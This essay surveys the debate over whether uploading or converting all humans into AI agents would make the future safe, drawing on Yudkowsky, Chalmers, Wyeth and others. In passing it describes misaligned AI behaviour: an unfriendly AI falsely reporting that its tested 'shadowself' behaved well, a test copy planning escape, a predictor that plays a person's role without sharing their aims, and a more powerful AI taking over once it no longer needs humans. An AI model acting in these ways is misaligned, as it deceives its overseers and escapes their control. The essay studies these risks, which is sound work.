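# Would turning all humans into AI agents be a safe route to a good future?

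## What would it mean to turn every human into an AI agent?

Converting a human into an AI agent means turning a living person into an agent that runs wholly or mainly on artificial hardware. An agent here is anything that makes plans and acts on them to reach its goals. A converted person would keep doing this from a computer, perhaps with a robotic or virtual body. Nobody has yet converted a human or any other mammal. The idea developed in robotics, philosophy and science fiction. It entered the debate over AI safety because some writers hoped that people could escape the danger from superhuman AI by becoming superhuman AI themselves.

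A machine would not have to hate people to pose that danger. Intelligence helps a mind reach its goals, but it does not guarantee that the goals are good. Extra resources and self-preservation are useful for almost any goal, so a powerful AI that was merely indifferent to human survival could cause human extinction, as *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) points out. Good goals are also hard to write, because human values are complex and people are often unaware of their own. A machine told to satisfy as many human preferences as possible might alter people's brains to give them desires that are easy to satisfy. Getting most of the values right may not be enough either. An AI that lacked only the value of novelty could fill a solar system with minds that live through one very pleasant experience over and over. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, a mind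 far more capable than any human in nearly every field, because people could not count on correcting its mistakes.

One response is to build friendly AI, meaning a human-level or superhuman AI whose own goals lead it to act benevolently toward people. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length work by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), defined it as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. This definition concerns behaviour and leaves the internal design open. The glossary adds that such an AI does what people ask as long as nobody else gets hurt, and that it "doesn't cause involuntary pain, death, alteration, or violation of personal environment".

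The word "alteration" matters here because conversion alters a person about as deeply as anything could. Yudkowsky imagined a "Sysop", a friendly superintelligence that would act as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system, and said it would refuse, for example, a request to upload and upgrade someone against their will.

### The routes from brain to machine

Most proposals for conversion rely on whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. A mind that runs this way is called an upload. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap whose vocabulary later work adopts, distinguish emulation from simulation. Suppose a system's state x changes with inputs I by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if the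 same inputs yield the same outputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if its own rule of change is also f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so that it produces those outputs through the same internal process. Because brains are noisy and probably chaotic, even a perfect copy would soon diverge from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker test, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

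The most developed route is to scan a brain and simulate it on a computer. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes the steps. Researchers first record the brain's activity while the animal is alive. After death they preserve the brain chemically, remove it, cut it into sections often just tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons across the images, and people correct its errors. Modellers then build a network with the same wiring, tune it until it reproduces the recorded activity, and connect it to a simulated or robotic body. By 2025, complete wiring diagrams at the level of single synapses, the junctions between neurons, existed only for small animals such as a roundworm and the fruit fly. The largest human sample was about one cubic millimetre of cortex, in which researchers had fully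 checked 104 of some 16,000 identified cells.

This route preserves the brain's pattern but none of its tissue. The body dies either before the slicing starts or because of it. Scanning could happen decades after death if a person has their brain frozen and leaves instructions to upload it later. In *Mind Uploading*, a philosopher's survey of the methods, Chalmers (2014) allows for this but notes that nobody knows whether freezing preserves enough information.

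A scan that left the brain unharmed would avoid the death, but it would leave two minds, the biological original and the upload. Such a scan would also be physically difficult. Sandberg and Bostrom report that in cats the pulse alone moves brain tissue by 110 to 266 micrometres, and that the diffusion of water limits magnetic resonance imaging to a resolution of about 7.7 micrometres. Emulation at the level of synapses needs finer detail than that. They thought a harmless scan would require at least very invasive probes or advanced medical nanomachines.

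Gradual replacement is the route that has most interested philosophers. Its best-known form comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986) asks the reader to imagine being in an operating room with a robot brain surgeon and a computer that is idle because it has no program. As Strout (1994) describes the procedure in *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, sensors on the robot's fingertips monitor the exposed brain cells. Once the computer has worked out what those cells do, it simulates them, and the robot removes the cells and connects the remaining tissue to the simulation. The robot and computer repeat this layer by layer until the skull is empty. In Moravec's version, the surgeon then withdraws its hand, the abandoned body dies, and the patient wakes in a new body.

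Chalmers describes a gentler version in which tiny devices each attach to one neuron, learn to imitate it and then take its place, perhaps sending the processing to a computer by radio. The body need not die, although no original neuron survives. Unlike scanning, gradual replacement keeps brain activity unbroken, and the person can stay awake throughout, but this doesn't settle whether the upload is the same person. Sandberg and Bostrom doubted that replacement would come first, because the equipment would have to scan a living, changing brain while connecting with it seamlessly, and anyone who could build it could more easily use it to take a brain apart.

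A machine might also gradually take over from a brain without anyone removing any part of the brain. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) propose an "exocortex", an artificial extension connected to the brain as closely as the brain's own parts are to each other. The person would at first be a partial upload. As the biological brain aged and failed, the extension would take over its functions, until the person existed only in the artificial part and could be copied or moved. The proposal depends on the outer layer of the brain working by variations of one general method throughout, so that engineers would not have to copy hundreds of separate methods. There is some evidence for this. When experimenters rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes into the hearing area of young animals' brains, that area developed representations of sights.

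The obvious difficulty is connecting the brain to the exocortex. The two halves of a human brain communicate through 200 to 250 million fibres, and Sotala and Valpola thought that joining two brains would probably take at least millions of connections. They had the same kind of interface in mind for the exocortex, but the technology of 2012 provided only hundreds of connections. Regions outside the cortex would also need replacements. How much of the person lasts would depend on the design. Sotala and Yampolskiy think someone whose extension shared the brain's basic architecture might keep their original values, while a connection to very unbrainlike programs could substantially change how the original brain worked.

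The easiest method leaves the brain alone and trains a model on diaries, messages and recordings to imitate the person. By the definitions above, this is simulation. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It can reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but its answer to a question about a childhood memory missing from the diary would most likely be a plausible invention. More data would help only to a point. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a brain has at least 10^14 synaptic strengths, and that recordings of a whole lifetime would contain less than 2 × 10^14 bits. That is under two bits per synapse, and a description of the brain would also have to specify which neurons connect to which.

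Chalmers is more hopeful that a superintelligent AI could reconstruct something close to a person from records, but a plan that requires superintelligence offers little protection against it. Imitation does not harm the body, and the person goes on living alongside a program that resembles them, so it is doubtful that anyone has been converted.

### Who "all" covers, and who it leaves out

"Convert all humans" can describe three quite different plans. One is a single programme that moves the whole population onto machines within a short time. It allows no hold-outs (people who decline conversion), so it needs either unanimous consent or force.

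It can also mean that everyone eventually converts by choice, whenever they want to. Until then, biological and converted people would share the world, possibly for generations. Yudkowsky's Sysop would work like this, upgrading those who asked, but that would require somebody to have already built a friendly superintelligence.

Under the third plan, a few people go first. Sotala and Yampolskiy consider uploading a research team and running it far faster than the rest of humanity, which would give its members extra time to work out how to make AI safe. Such a group might have tremendous power, so its members would have to be extremely trustworthy. This plan would not convert all humans, though it could be the first stage of doing so. Arguments about one plan do not easily carry over to another. Good reasons to trust a dozen carefully chosen uploads are not reasons to trust eight billion unselected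 ones, and a technology that could convert a dozen people in time might be decades too late for everyone else.

All three plans differ from replacing humanity with unrelated AI, because in a conversion each agent begins as a particular human being. The same writers often discuss both ideas, as Moravec does in his book *Mind Children* (1988). *No Loyalty to DNA*, Leithauser's (1989) review in *The New Yorker*, describes the book's main subject as the emergence of new life-forms that would "mature into entities as complex as ourselves". Those robots would be humanity's descendants only in a figurative sense.

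Brain-inspired AI, which engineers build from partial knowledge of how brains work, fails that test however human it seems, because it isn't any particular person. But uploads that later changed enough might be hard to tell from a replacement for humanity. Moravec himself thought they would have to become radically non-human to keep up with AI designed for computers.

### From Moravec to *Diaspora*

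The idea predates the computer. Sandberg and Bostrom trace it to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people replacing their brain cells with synthetic ones without a break in consciousness. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), a central computer stores the minds of a city's inhabitants and makes new bodies for them.

Moravec offered his operating-room scene as a serious solution to "the annoying certainty that we will be overtaken" by superintelligent machines. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later described a slower path to the same end. As Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise it, people would start with brain-computer interfaces, then use microscopic robots inside the brain to raise their intelligence, and finally upload their minds fully.

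Greg Egan's late-1990s novel *Diaspora* shows what a largely converted humanity might look like. Most people in it live as software in communities called polises, some inhabit robot bodies, and a minority remain flesh and blood. When a burst of radiation from colliding neutron stars threatens life on Earth, citizens of the polises go to the biological people and offer to let them join, but not all of them accept. Yudkowsky listed the novel among his references in 2001.

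### What a safe route would have to achieve

Scholars have not agreed on whether any of this is desirable. In *Aspects of Mind Uploading*, Häggström (2021) reviewed the technology's prospects and its philosophical and ethical problems, and found the question of whether to move towards it "as unclear as ever". The doubts concern five conditions, all of which a route to a good future would have to meet.

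1. Conversion arrives in time. If an unfriendly superintelligence comes first, there may be nobody left to convert. Sotala and Yampolskiy think it unclear whether uploading could come before human-level AI.
2. The converted minds stay benevolent. Uploads could practise self-modification, making deliberate changes to their own workings, including their motives, with a precision that no human has ever had.
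3. Their society stays stable. Even if every upload is decent on the first day, copying and competition could produce value drift, a gradual change in what the population cares about. Uploads might also attack one another, or build the dangerous AI that conversion was supposed to forestall.
4. The people survive as conscious beings. Chalmers divides this into two questions: whether an upload is conscious, and whether it is the person who went in. Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that uploads could help to guard against dangerous AI even if the answer to both were no. That may be so, but the people who had given up their bodies would not be there to enjoy the result.
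5. Those who refuse are not wronged. Yudkowsky's definition rules out involuntary alteration, so forced conversion fails it however well the converted fare afterwards. Hold-outs would also need protection from neighbours who might come to think and act much faster than they do.

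## Why might converting everyone lead to a good future?

The case for conversion is easiest to judge as a single argument, although its parts come from different writers and few of them proposed converting everyone.

1. Unless disaster or deliberate choice prevents it, people will eventually build minds far more capable than any human, and the values of those minds will largely decide what happens next. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosophical study of runaway growth in machine intelligence, supplies this premise.
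2. A mind that starts as a particular person starts with that person's basic values, so nobody has to specify human values for a machine. Chalmers supplies this too, and the computer scientist Cole Wyeth has defended a version of it.
3. A converted person is one agent, so there is no separate AI whose goals could differ from theirs. This comes from Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*.
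4. AI cannot push people aside if they match its speed and ability. Moravec, Kurzweil and the neuroscientist Randal Koene supply this premise. Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, adds that if everyone rises together, nobody is at anyone else's mercy.
5. Posthuman lives could be far better than ours. This is the central hope of transhumanism, a loose movement that favours using technology to overcome biological limits.

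Therefore, if everyone converts, the most capable minds will have human values, no group will be able to dominate the rest, and people will live better than they otherwise could.

The argument depends on conversion arriving in time and on people surviving it. Even if both happen, much of the argument doesn't require converting everyone. A single decent upload with enough power would be a superintelligence with human values, and there would be no separate AI to align. The reasons to convert everyone are to keep people equal and to share the benefits.

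### Values that nobody has to write down

Chalmers divides future AI into human-based AI, which is an enhanced or emulated person, and non-human-based AI, which engineers design. The designers of a non-human-based AI have to choose how to give it good values, and he sees a problem with each of the obvious ways. A machine that values fulfilling human desires may simply change the desires, as described above. One that values the same things people value may compete with people for them.

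Human-based AI avoids that choice. Chalmers expects an emulation to keep its source's basic values, though its circumstances could change the less basic ones. For example, the ordinary desire for self-preservation might lead emulations to value emulations more highly than biological people do. Emulations would probably inherit human failings, but he notes that "these are at least imperfections that we understand well". His maxims for surviving an intelligence explosion begin with "Human-based AI first (if possible)". He doubted it would be possible, because other kinds of AI could easily arrive sooner and he thought it unrealistic to deter all research on them. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wanted friendly AI to be built first.

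How much this advantage matters depends on whether rationality leads to morality. David Hume held that a perfectly rational being could have any values. If so, a mind's starting values matter a great deal, which makes a human starting point valuable. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, then any superintelligence might turn out benign, and there would be no special reason to trust one that began as a person. Chalmers leans towards Hume but is not certain.

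Good starting values might also be lost later. Chalmers imagines a crisis in which saving the world requires creating a powerful successor immediately, with no time to get its values right. Uploads could face that choice as easily as any other AI.

### One agent instead of two

Most work on AI safety concerns two parties, a human and an AI whose goals may differ from the human's. Turchin and colleagues point out that this difference disappears if the AI grows around a human core, for instance through brain implants and an exocortex, or if it is a human emulation, because there is then "only one agent whose value system is evolving".

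Their paper sorts proposals by whether they make one AI safe or every AI in the world safe. It groups the worldwide solutions under four headings: having no advanced AI, having one AI that prevents others, having many AIs that police each other, and putting humans inside the AI. The last group includes people joined through neural interfaces, a swarm of uploads that together form a superintelligence, and a single upload that works as an "AI Nanny", guarding the world against any other superintelligence. It also includes companies and states that gradually become superintelligent with their people still inside them.

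Any such system could suffer what Turchin and colleagues, following Bostrom, call a "second transition", in which a more powerful AI appears inside the system and no longer needs the humans. They conclude that humans inside AI would still need some kind of AI police to stop this. That is a large concession, because merging people with AI would then not by itself remove the danger from AI that has no person in it.

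Turchin and colleagues warn that the person at the core may want things that are bad for everyone else, which would bring back the original problem, so they consider that person's ethics crucial. *3. Uploading*, part of an online series on AI and ethics, argues that uploads are not aligned with humans or with each other, because humans are not aligned with other humans. If all eight billion people were converted, each agent would agree with itself, but the agents would still have to settle their disagreements with each other, and they would have far more power to use in doing so.

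Having many AI agents might be safer than having one. Turchin and colleagues describe a network of many AIs, possibly uploads, whose combined intelligence far exceeds that of any one member. The network could restrain a member that tried to grow without limit, as an immune system restrains a cancerous cell. Because the members would have different values, one mistake about what is good would also be less likely to spread to all of them. But the members would have to cooperate, and the paper leaves open whether such a network would be stable, collapse into war or end in a dictatorship.

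### Keeping level with the machines

Chalmers sees four possible outcomes for people once machines surpass humans: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Isolation means little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one side lives in its own virtual world. Inferiority means sharing a world with machines that greatly outclass us. Integration means becoming superintelligent ourselves.

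Chalmers settles on integration by ruling out the alternatives. Extinction is plainly against people's interests. Isolation would cut them off from progress elsewhere. Inferiority may be unworkable, because the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster than human brains, and it would threaten to make human lives much less significant. It might be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything else, but Chalmers would still much rather be their peer. That leaves integration, either by enhancing brains directly or by emulating them and then enhancing the emulations. He thinks people would probably have to give up their biological brains entirely to match the machines in the long run.

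This explains why somebody might want integration, but it doesn't show that integration is safe. Chalmers also allows that integration could come after superintelligence, with help from machines designed to value human enhancement. In that case somebody would already have built a superintelligence with good values, so conversion would be a benefit of safe AI rather than the way people made AI safe.

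Moravec and Kurzweil wanted people to convert earlier. Moravec expected machines to overtake anyone who stayed biological, and Kurzweil's path from brain interfaces to uploading would let people advance alongside the machines. It is plausible that equal ability would protect people, since a person who thinks as fast as an AI can bargain with it, compete with it and notice when it cheats. But it protects them only if they can reach it while remaining recognisably themselves, and keeping up may require them to change a great deal.

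Cortese offered the most literal plan for keeping everyone at the same level, in a paper for a 2014 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He presented human uplift as an alternative to friendly AI, and in particular to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposed superintelligence that would work out what humanity would want if people were smarter and more inclined to agree. Cortese doubted that such a machine's goals would stay fixed while it rewrote itself. Even if they did, he thought it wrong to let one agent decide humanity's fate, because people have a deep need to determine their own lives. He also thought it wrong to bind a self-modifying AI to values its makers had chosen.

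On this view, the danger is relative superintelligence, where one agent is much more intelligent than the others around it. Cortese's AI would improve itself in steps. At each step, it would devise a test to compare its intelligence with people's, find a way to raise human intelligence to the level it was aiming for, and do so before going further. Many minds would then work on the world's problems independently, and Cortese thought their agreement would be more trustworthy than one machine's answer.

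These steps would be harder for people than for the AI. The AI can improve itself by editing a file, but a person has to alter living tissue, and altering too much at once might break the continuity of their experience. Cortese's solution is gradual uploading, which would turn people into software they could edit as easily as the AI edits itself.

The plan has a serious gap because the AI must keep the goal of raising humans every time it modifies itself, and Cortese wanted to avoid designing a goal that survives repeated self-modification. If the AI drops the goal even once, it can leave everyone behind. Cortese also treats intelligence as roughly equivalent to control over the world, but someone who owned most of the world's computers would have much more control than an equally intelligent person who owned none.

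### Better lives

Transhumanists argue that, apart from any safety benefits, conversion could help people overcome human limits. A life of seventy or eighty years is too short for many projects. Human brains may be too limited to solve some old philosophical problems, and people's moods tend to return to a level set largely by their genes. An upload could keep backup copies in case of accidents, travel as information at the speed of light and perhaps improve its own memory and mood.

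Transhumanists also suspect that the best posthuman experiences are ones we cannot imagine, just as chimpanzees cannot imagine what it is like to have human ambitions or a philosophy. The usual argument for pursuing goods that nobody can yet appreciate is that something can be valuable to a person now if they would want to want it after getting to know it fully and thinking clearly. Posthuman goods might therefore already fit our values without our knowing it. But a person who came to know posthuman life fully might instead decide that they didn't want it.

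This is the argument that most clearly extends to everyone. Transhumanists think it would be unfair to restrict such lives to a small elite, and they don't accept that a new population of superior beings would make up for the loss of the existing one. About 150,000 people die every day, which on this view is a reason to hurry. However, transhumanists usually insist that people should choose their own enhancements and be free to stay as they are, so their argument supports offering conversion to everyone rather than converting everyone.

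### Learning a person without scanning a brain

All of this depends on being able to make the agents, and nobody can yet scan a human brain in enough detail to upload it. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (Cole Wyeth, 2025) proposes training a program to imitate a person so well that it would in effect become an upload.

Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo, begins by imagining that someone scans a person's brain and runs the copy faster than the original. He is confident that a typical copy would care at least a little about its original, a claim he calls "weak upload sufficiency". The strong version is that the copy's aims could match the original's almost perfectly, which he thinks is approximately true of some people. He suspects that even closely matched aims would diverge over time unless the copy kept studying its original.

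Wyeth also argues for "weak upload necessity", the idea that it is very hard to build anything smarter than a person and aligned with them unless it contains an emulation of them. The strong version is that no other kind of successor could be perfectly aligned. His reason is that a person's values may be nearly as complex as their whole mind, so working them out exactly would mean running the mind. He knows of no airtight mathematical argument for or against these claims. His confidence comes partly from never having seen a convincing alignment plan other than uploading, but that is weak evidence that none exists.

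Imitation learning trains a program on records of what someone did in various circumstances until it can predict what they would do in others. Michael Cohen argues in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a program that took over the world and killed everyone would be a very poor imitation of a human, since no human has ever done this. Wyeth likes the general direction but suspects that large neural networks would not be safe imitators by default.

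Yudkowsky worries that predicting a person can be harder than being that person. A model of someone's brain only has to produce an action, but a predictor must assign a probability to the action the person actually took, out of a huge number of possible ones. Getting those probabilities from a brain model could mean running it many times. Training might therefore produce a system that is smarter than the person and plays their role without sharing their aims. He has compared such a predictor to an alien actress.

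Wyeth wants to make the prediction so easy that an actress has no advantage. If a person's next action followed with certainty from what the program could observe, predicting it would take no more work than producing it, and a plain model of the person would do. He would therefore give the program detailed recordings from the person's brain and body. One can write its task as estimating

P(aₜ | cₜ, bₜ₋d),

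where aₜ is the person's action at time t, cₜ is their circumstances and bₜ₋d is brain data from a time d earlier. If d is almost zero, the program can cheat by reading off a decision the person has already made. The trainers would therefore make d longer as training went on, so that the program had to reproduce more and more of the person's thinking itself. They would also train it from scratch. Wyeth warns strongly against adapting a large existing model, because the result might start out much smarter than the person.

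The hardest requirement, according to a note Wyeth added to the post, is that the program's inputs must contain everything outside the person that bears on what they do next, so that it never has to predict anything else. Suppose the person is on the phone and the program cannot hear the caller. It could then predict the person better by modelling the caller, and perhaps the caller's friends and employer too. It would be on its way to becoming a general predictor of the world, with abilities the person never had. Wyeth thinks preventing this would take a very carefully constructed environment, and he is not sure how difficult it would be in practice.

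A controlled environment creates a difficulty because the finished agent has to behave like the person outside that environment and keep learning as the person would have. If its later learning came from some other training method, the agent would be only partly an imitation, and its good start would guarantee much less. Wyeth accepts that this requires a theory of learning that nobody has yet.

A working emulation would probably still be less capable than rival AI using the same computing power. Wyeth suggests that emulations could do safety research at perhaps a hundred times human speed if people could pause more dangerous kinds of AI in the meantime. Without a pause, the emulations would have to improve themselves while keeping their values, which he thinks would be very hard. The plan therefore depends heavily on a pause that it does nothing to bring about. Wyeth argued in *The hard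 core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* (2026) that every approach to alignment, presumably including this one, faces the same obstacle.

Wyeth is betting that good enough training would make the program reproduce a person's thinking as well as their behaviour. Even if he is right, the original person stays biological, so whether anyone has been converted is as doubtful as it is with a model trained on diaries.

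### The argument over the imitation plan

One commenter on the post pointed out that any powerful program dealing with a person, friendly or not, would build an accurate model of them. Wyeth replied that having such a model is different from making decisions centred on it. Another commenter suggested training one network to emulate all of humanity. Wyeth answered that a simulation of everyone has no values of its own until somebody adds something like a voting system, and that he would rather align an AI with each person and "let them work it out".

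That answer left others uneasy. One commenter thought that an AI with the values of certain manipulative or fanatical people would be as dangerous as any rogue AI. Wyeth thought this a much smaller risk than unaligned AI. He had in mind more than ten emulations once the technology was well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the decent majority could band together against the rest, as people do now. He was less definite in answering a commenter who feared that owners would secretly abuse emulations on private servers. He agreed that people should have a plan, but expected much work to go into one if uploading became practical.

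The longest exchange was with Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI safety and moral philosophy for many years. Dai argued that the case for upload necessity rests on a disputed view of ethics. People have emotions, drives and intuitions that often conflict. If there are facts about the right way to turn these into consistent preferences, an AI that is not an emulation might discover and use them, while an emulated human might be unable or unwilling to. If there are no such facts, emulation would be the only way forward. Wyeth leans towards thinking that there are none, but he denied that his plan depends on it. He said that uploads could prosper as long as some of them could work out what they should want, and that they would have plenty of time to do so once the immediate danger had passed. This is a reasonable defence of the plan, but it gives little support to the claim that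 only an emulation can be aligned.

Dai also feared that flawed people with the resources of whole stars or galaxies might cause suffering on an enormous scale, or merely waste most of the future's potential. Wyeth shared the fear about suffering and hoped that good government and careful selection of the first uploads could deal with it. He cared less about losing, say, 10 or 20 percent of the potential, because his main aim was to prevent extinction. Dai answered that choosing people for their skill at philosophy would favour atheists, among other biases, and that many people would oppose handing power to an unrepresentative group. Dai preferred to pause AI for decades, make humans more intelligent and solve the philosophical problems first. Wyeth would have welcomed a long pause but thought it unachievable, since cheaper computing would make it ever harder to enforce.

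They also disagreed about who would go first. Dai had assumed the plan was to upload everyone as close to the same time as possible, and asked why the first uploads would choose to upload anyone else once they had power. Wyeth said he would fight to be uploaded but could not be sure of it. If he were among the first, he said, he would probably upload many people from his own intellectual community next, and would not make himself a singleton, meaning a sole authority able to stop any rival from threatening it. He may well mean this, but everyone still waiting would depend on the goodwill of those already uploaded. Uploading everyone together would avoid this problem, if it were possible.

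## How did the first writers on friendly AI judge the idea?

By 2001, the plan of making people superintelligent before any machine was familiar enough that Yudkowsky included it in the frequently asked questions at the end of *Creating Friendly AI*. Question 3.5 is whether it would be safer for an uploaded human, or a community of them, to become the first superintelligence. Yudkowsky answered no, and wrote that even people who already had a working uploading device should prefer a friendly AI to go first.

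Yudkowsky's answer was conditional on the AI being, in an ideal world, plainly more trustworthy than any person or group of people before anyone gave it real power. If it was not, nobody should launch it. He was therefore comparing uploads with an AI that had already proved itself better than they were, and it is hard to see how uploads could win that comparison. The important question is whether anyone could build such an AI and recognise it. Yudkowsky was not a neutral judge of this, since he worked at the Singularity Institute, which existed to develop friendly AI.

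### How an AI could earn more trust than a person

Yudkowsky thought an AI could outdo a person partly because developers could put it through "wisdom tournaments", tests that nobody can run on a person. He based them on the observation that humans needed science because they deceive themselves so easily, and developed much of their moral philosophy by correcting for their own selfishness. An AI that was nice from the start would never have had to correct for anything, so it might cope badly with a "philosophy-breaker", a discovery that overturns someone's whole outlook. Yudkowsky said he had been through several and was still altruistic. He wanted an AI that everyone would agree was more likely than he or any other human candidate to stay altruistic through the next one.

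In a tournament, the AI solves a problem and then solves it again under a handicap. Unlike a person, an AI could shut off its relevant memories and repeat the problem any number of times. The handicap might be having half its mind switched off, being given false facts and bad moral advice, or facing a situation where a terrible act seems to serve a good end. Yudkowsky also suggested giving it an instinct to kill. If the handicapped version fails, the AI looks for a general rule that would have prevented the failure. The rule may contain no more advance knowledge of the answer than a human had when first solving the same problem.

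Even in a test, running an AI with an instinct to kill directly seemed "vastly unsafe" to Yudkowsky, and he thought sealing it inside a restricted program would put only one small barrier in its way. He was not sure how to solve this. His best idea was for the AI to imagine the damaged version of itself, which he called a "shadowself", while watching all the shadowself's thoughts and stopping it if it started planning to escape. There would be two layers of safeguards, the first built to handle twice the expected trouble and the second ten times. If the first layer ever failed, he thought the developers should give up on tournaments, perhaps permanently.

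Under this arrangement, the AI supervises its own test, so people have to rely on it to report its failures honestly, as a friendly AI would. An unfriendly AI would have every reason to claim that its shadowself had behaved well. Yudkowsky reserved the moral tournaments for mature AIs that already understood themselves well, so the tournaments could strengthen people's existing trust in an AI but could hardly create it.

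He was also picturing a kind of AI that nobody has built, one that would understand its own source code, keep its goals in a form its programmers could follow and switch parts of itself off on purpose. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers adjusted in training. He was right that developers would be able to copy, reset and repeatedly test an AI. But nobody can reliably read a network's goals from those numbers, which removes much of the advantage he claimed for AI over uploads. An upload would be similarly hard to read, and people could copy and reset it too. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that researchers could record all the relevant activity in an uploaded brain and try out changes on copies. The same tournaments would then be possible in principle, although filling a copy of somebody with false beliefs and an urge to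 kill would be a horrible thing to do to them.

### When waiting costs more than it gains

Yudkowsky allowed that, as an exception, it might be right to launch an AI that was good but not overwhelmingly so, because something else could destroy the world while its developers were perfecting it. His rule was that it is better not to wait if the difference in risk between the options is small compared with the risk of catastrophe during the delay. The options might be a friendly AI and an upload, or today's AI and tomorrow's. The catastrophe might come from military nanotechnology, biological warfare or somebody else's unfriendly AI.

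He gave no numbers, but it is easy to see how the rule works with invented ones. Suppose an upload is ready now and would make a good superintelligence with probability 0.8. A friendly AI would do so with probability 0.9, but it is not ready, and every year of waiting carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. The chance that the world survives t years of waiting and that the AI then turns out well is 0.9 × 0.99^t. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

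0.9 × 0.99^t > 0.8,

which means that

t < ln(0.8/0.9) / ln(0.99) ≈ 11.7 years.

After a ten-year wait, the overall chance of success is about 81.4%, slightly better than the 80% chance from launching the upload at once. After fifteen years it falls to 77.4%, which is worse than launching at once. The table shows the longest worthwhile wait for some other values, with the upload's chance kept at 80%.

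| Yearly risk of catastrophe | AI succeeds with probability 0.85 | AI succeeds with probability 0.9 | AI succeeds with probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 61 years | 118 years | 213 years |
| 1% | 6.0 years | 11.7 years | 21.2 years |
| 3% | 2.0 years | 3.9 years | 7.0 years |

The yearly risk matters at least as much as the quality of the AI. At 1% a year, even an AI that was certain to turn out well would justify waiting only about 22 years. The risk might also rise as rival AI projects advance. If it started at 1% and grew by half a percentage point each year, waiting for the AI with a 0.9 chance of turning out well would stop being worthwhile during the sixth year. These figures assume that a good superintelligence of either kind would end the danger. An upload that thought no better or faster than its original would not, so 0.8 would be too high in that case.

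Yudkowsky wrote the rule mainly to decide when to launch an imperfect AI. That is also the more realistic case in 2026, because powerful AI exists and human uploads do not. Suppose an AI available now has a 0.75 probability of turning out well, and uploads, which are still some years away, have a 0.8 probability. If the yearly risk is 1%, it is worth waiting up to about 6.4 years for the uploads. If the AI's probability is only 0.4, the limit rises to about 69 years. Someone who deeply distrusts AI and thinks fairly well of human nature could therefore reasonably wait decades for uploads. But they would have to stop everyone else from launching an AI in the meantime, or the yearly risk would be far above 1%.

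Yudkowsky was in a hurry partly because of nanotechnology. He argued that AI should come first, because safe AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI. Self-copying nanomachines still do not exist, and AI has become the more pressing danger, so this reason for haste is much weaker than it looked in 2001.

### Friendly AI first, uploading afterwards

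Still, Yudkowsky did not oppose conversion. In section 5.9 of *Creating Friendly AI*, he expected that everyone would eventually be able to upload, but only after a friendly AI, which he called the "Transition Guide", had made the world safe. This AI would be intelligent enough to affect the world in ways no group of humans could, and he thought self-modifying AI was the easiest way to reach that level.

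The Guide would first develop nanotechnology by the quickest route. It would then build the Sysop, or become it, and spread tiny machines across the Earth. Finally, it would offer every living person the choice to upload and receive a six-billionth share of the solar system (the world had about six billion people at the time), stay on Earth, or stay for a while and think about it. Yudkowsky compared this to the "Introdus", the mass move into software in Egan's *Diaspora*. He borrowed the term "pedestrians" for those who stayed behind and said they would keep their rights.

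He had also noticed a problem with dividing the solar system among minds that can copy themselves. If it were divided equally again whenever a new mind appeared, people could make themselves poor within seconds by cloning themselves. He suggested dividing everything once, among the people alive at the time, and keeping track of who owned what. Anyone who wanted to create a new citizen would have to give it enough computing power to run at full speed and keep forming memories for a very long time.

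The result could look much like a fully converted humanity, but conversion would be a benefit of safe AI rather than the means to it, as in the late integration Chalmers allowed for. Yudkowsky wanted a single authority like the Sysop because he thought one aggressor among many superintelligences would be enough to start a disaster. He trusted an AI with the job because he saw the abuse of power as an evolved human habit.

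Three years later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) set out what such an AI should try to do. Under this plan, which Cortese later rejected, the AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. It would also decide this way whether people should become uploads, instead of converting them at the start.

One of Yudkowsky's examples suggests why he would not have settled for uploading people as they are. Fred wants to kill Steve and says this is because Steve hurts others. His real reason is that he hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. An AI that extrapolated Fred's wishes would find that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so it would not count the murder as something Fred really wants. Yudkowsky used "human" for what people are and "humane" for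 what they wish they were. An uploaded Fred would still be only human in this sense, so he would go on hating Steve and might have many more ways to kill him.

The AI in this plan would also be cautious about how people might change. If it extrapolated far enough, it might reach versions of people too strange for the originals to understand. Yudkowsky wanted these versions to be much better able to forbid things than to demand them. If they valued cheesecake enormously for some incomprehensible reason, that would be a good reason to avoid destroying all the cheesecake, but not a good reason to fill everyone's life with it. Conversion has no such limit, so someone who had really become that strange could act on all their new desires at once.

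The two approaches still overlap, because an AI might need a complete readout of a person's brain to extrapolate their wishes, and that readout is much of what uploading requires. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention a more direct combination, in which an AI would learn human goals from an upload's brain while the upload gave it feedback.

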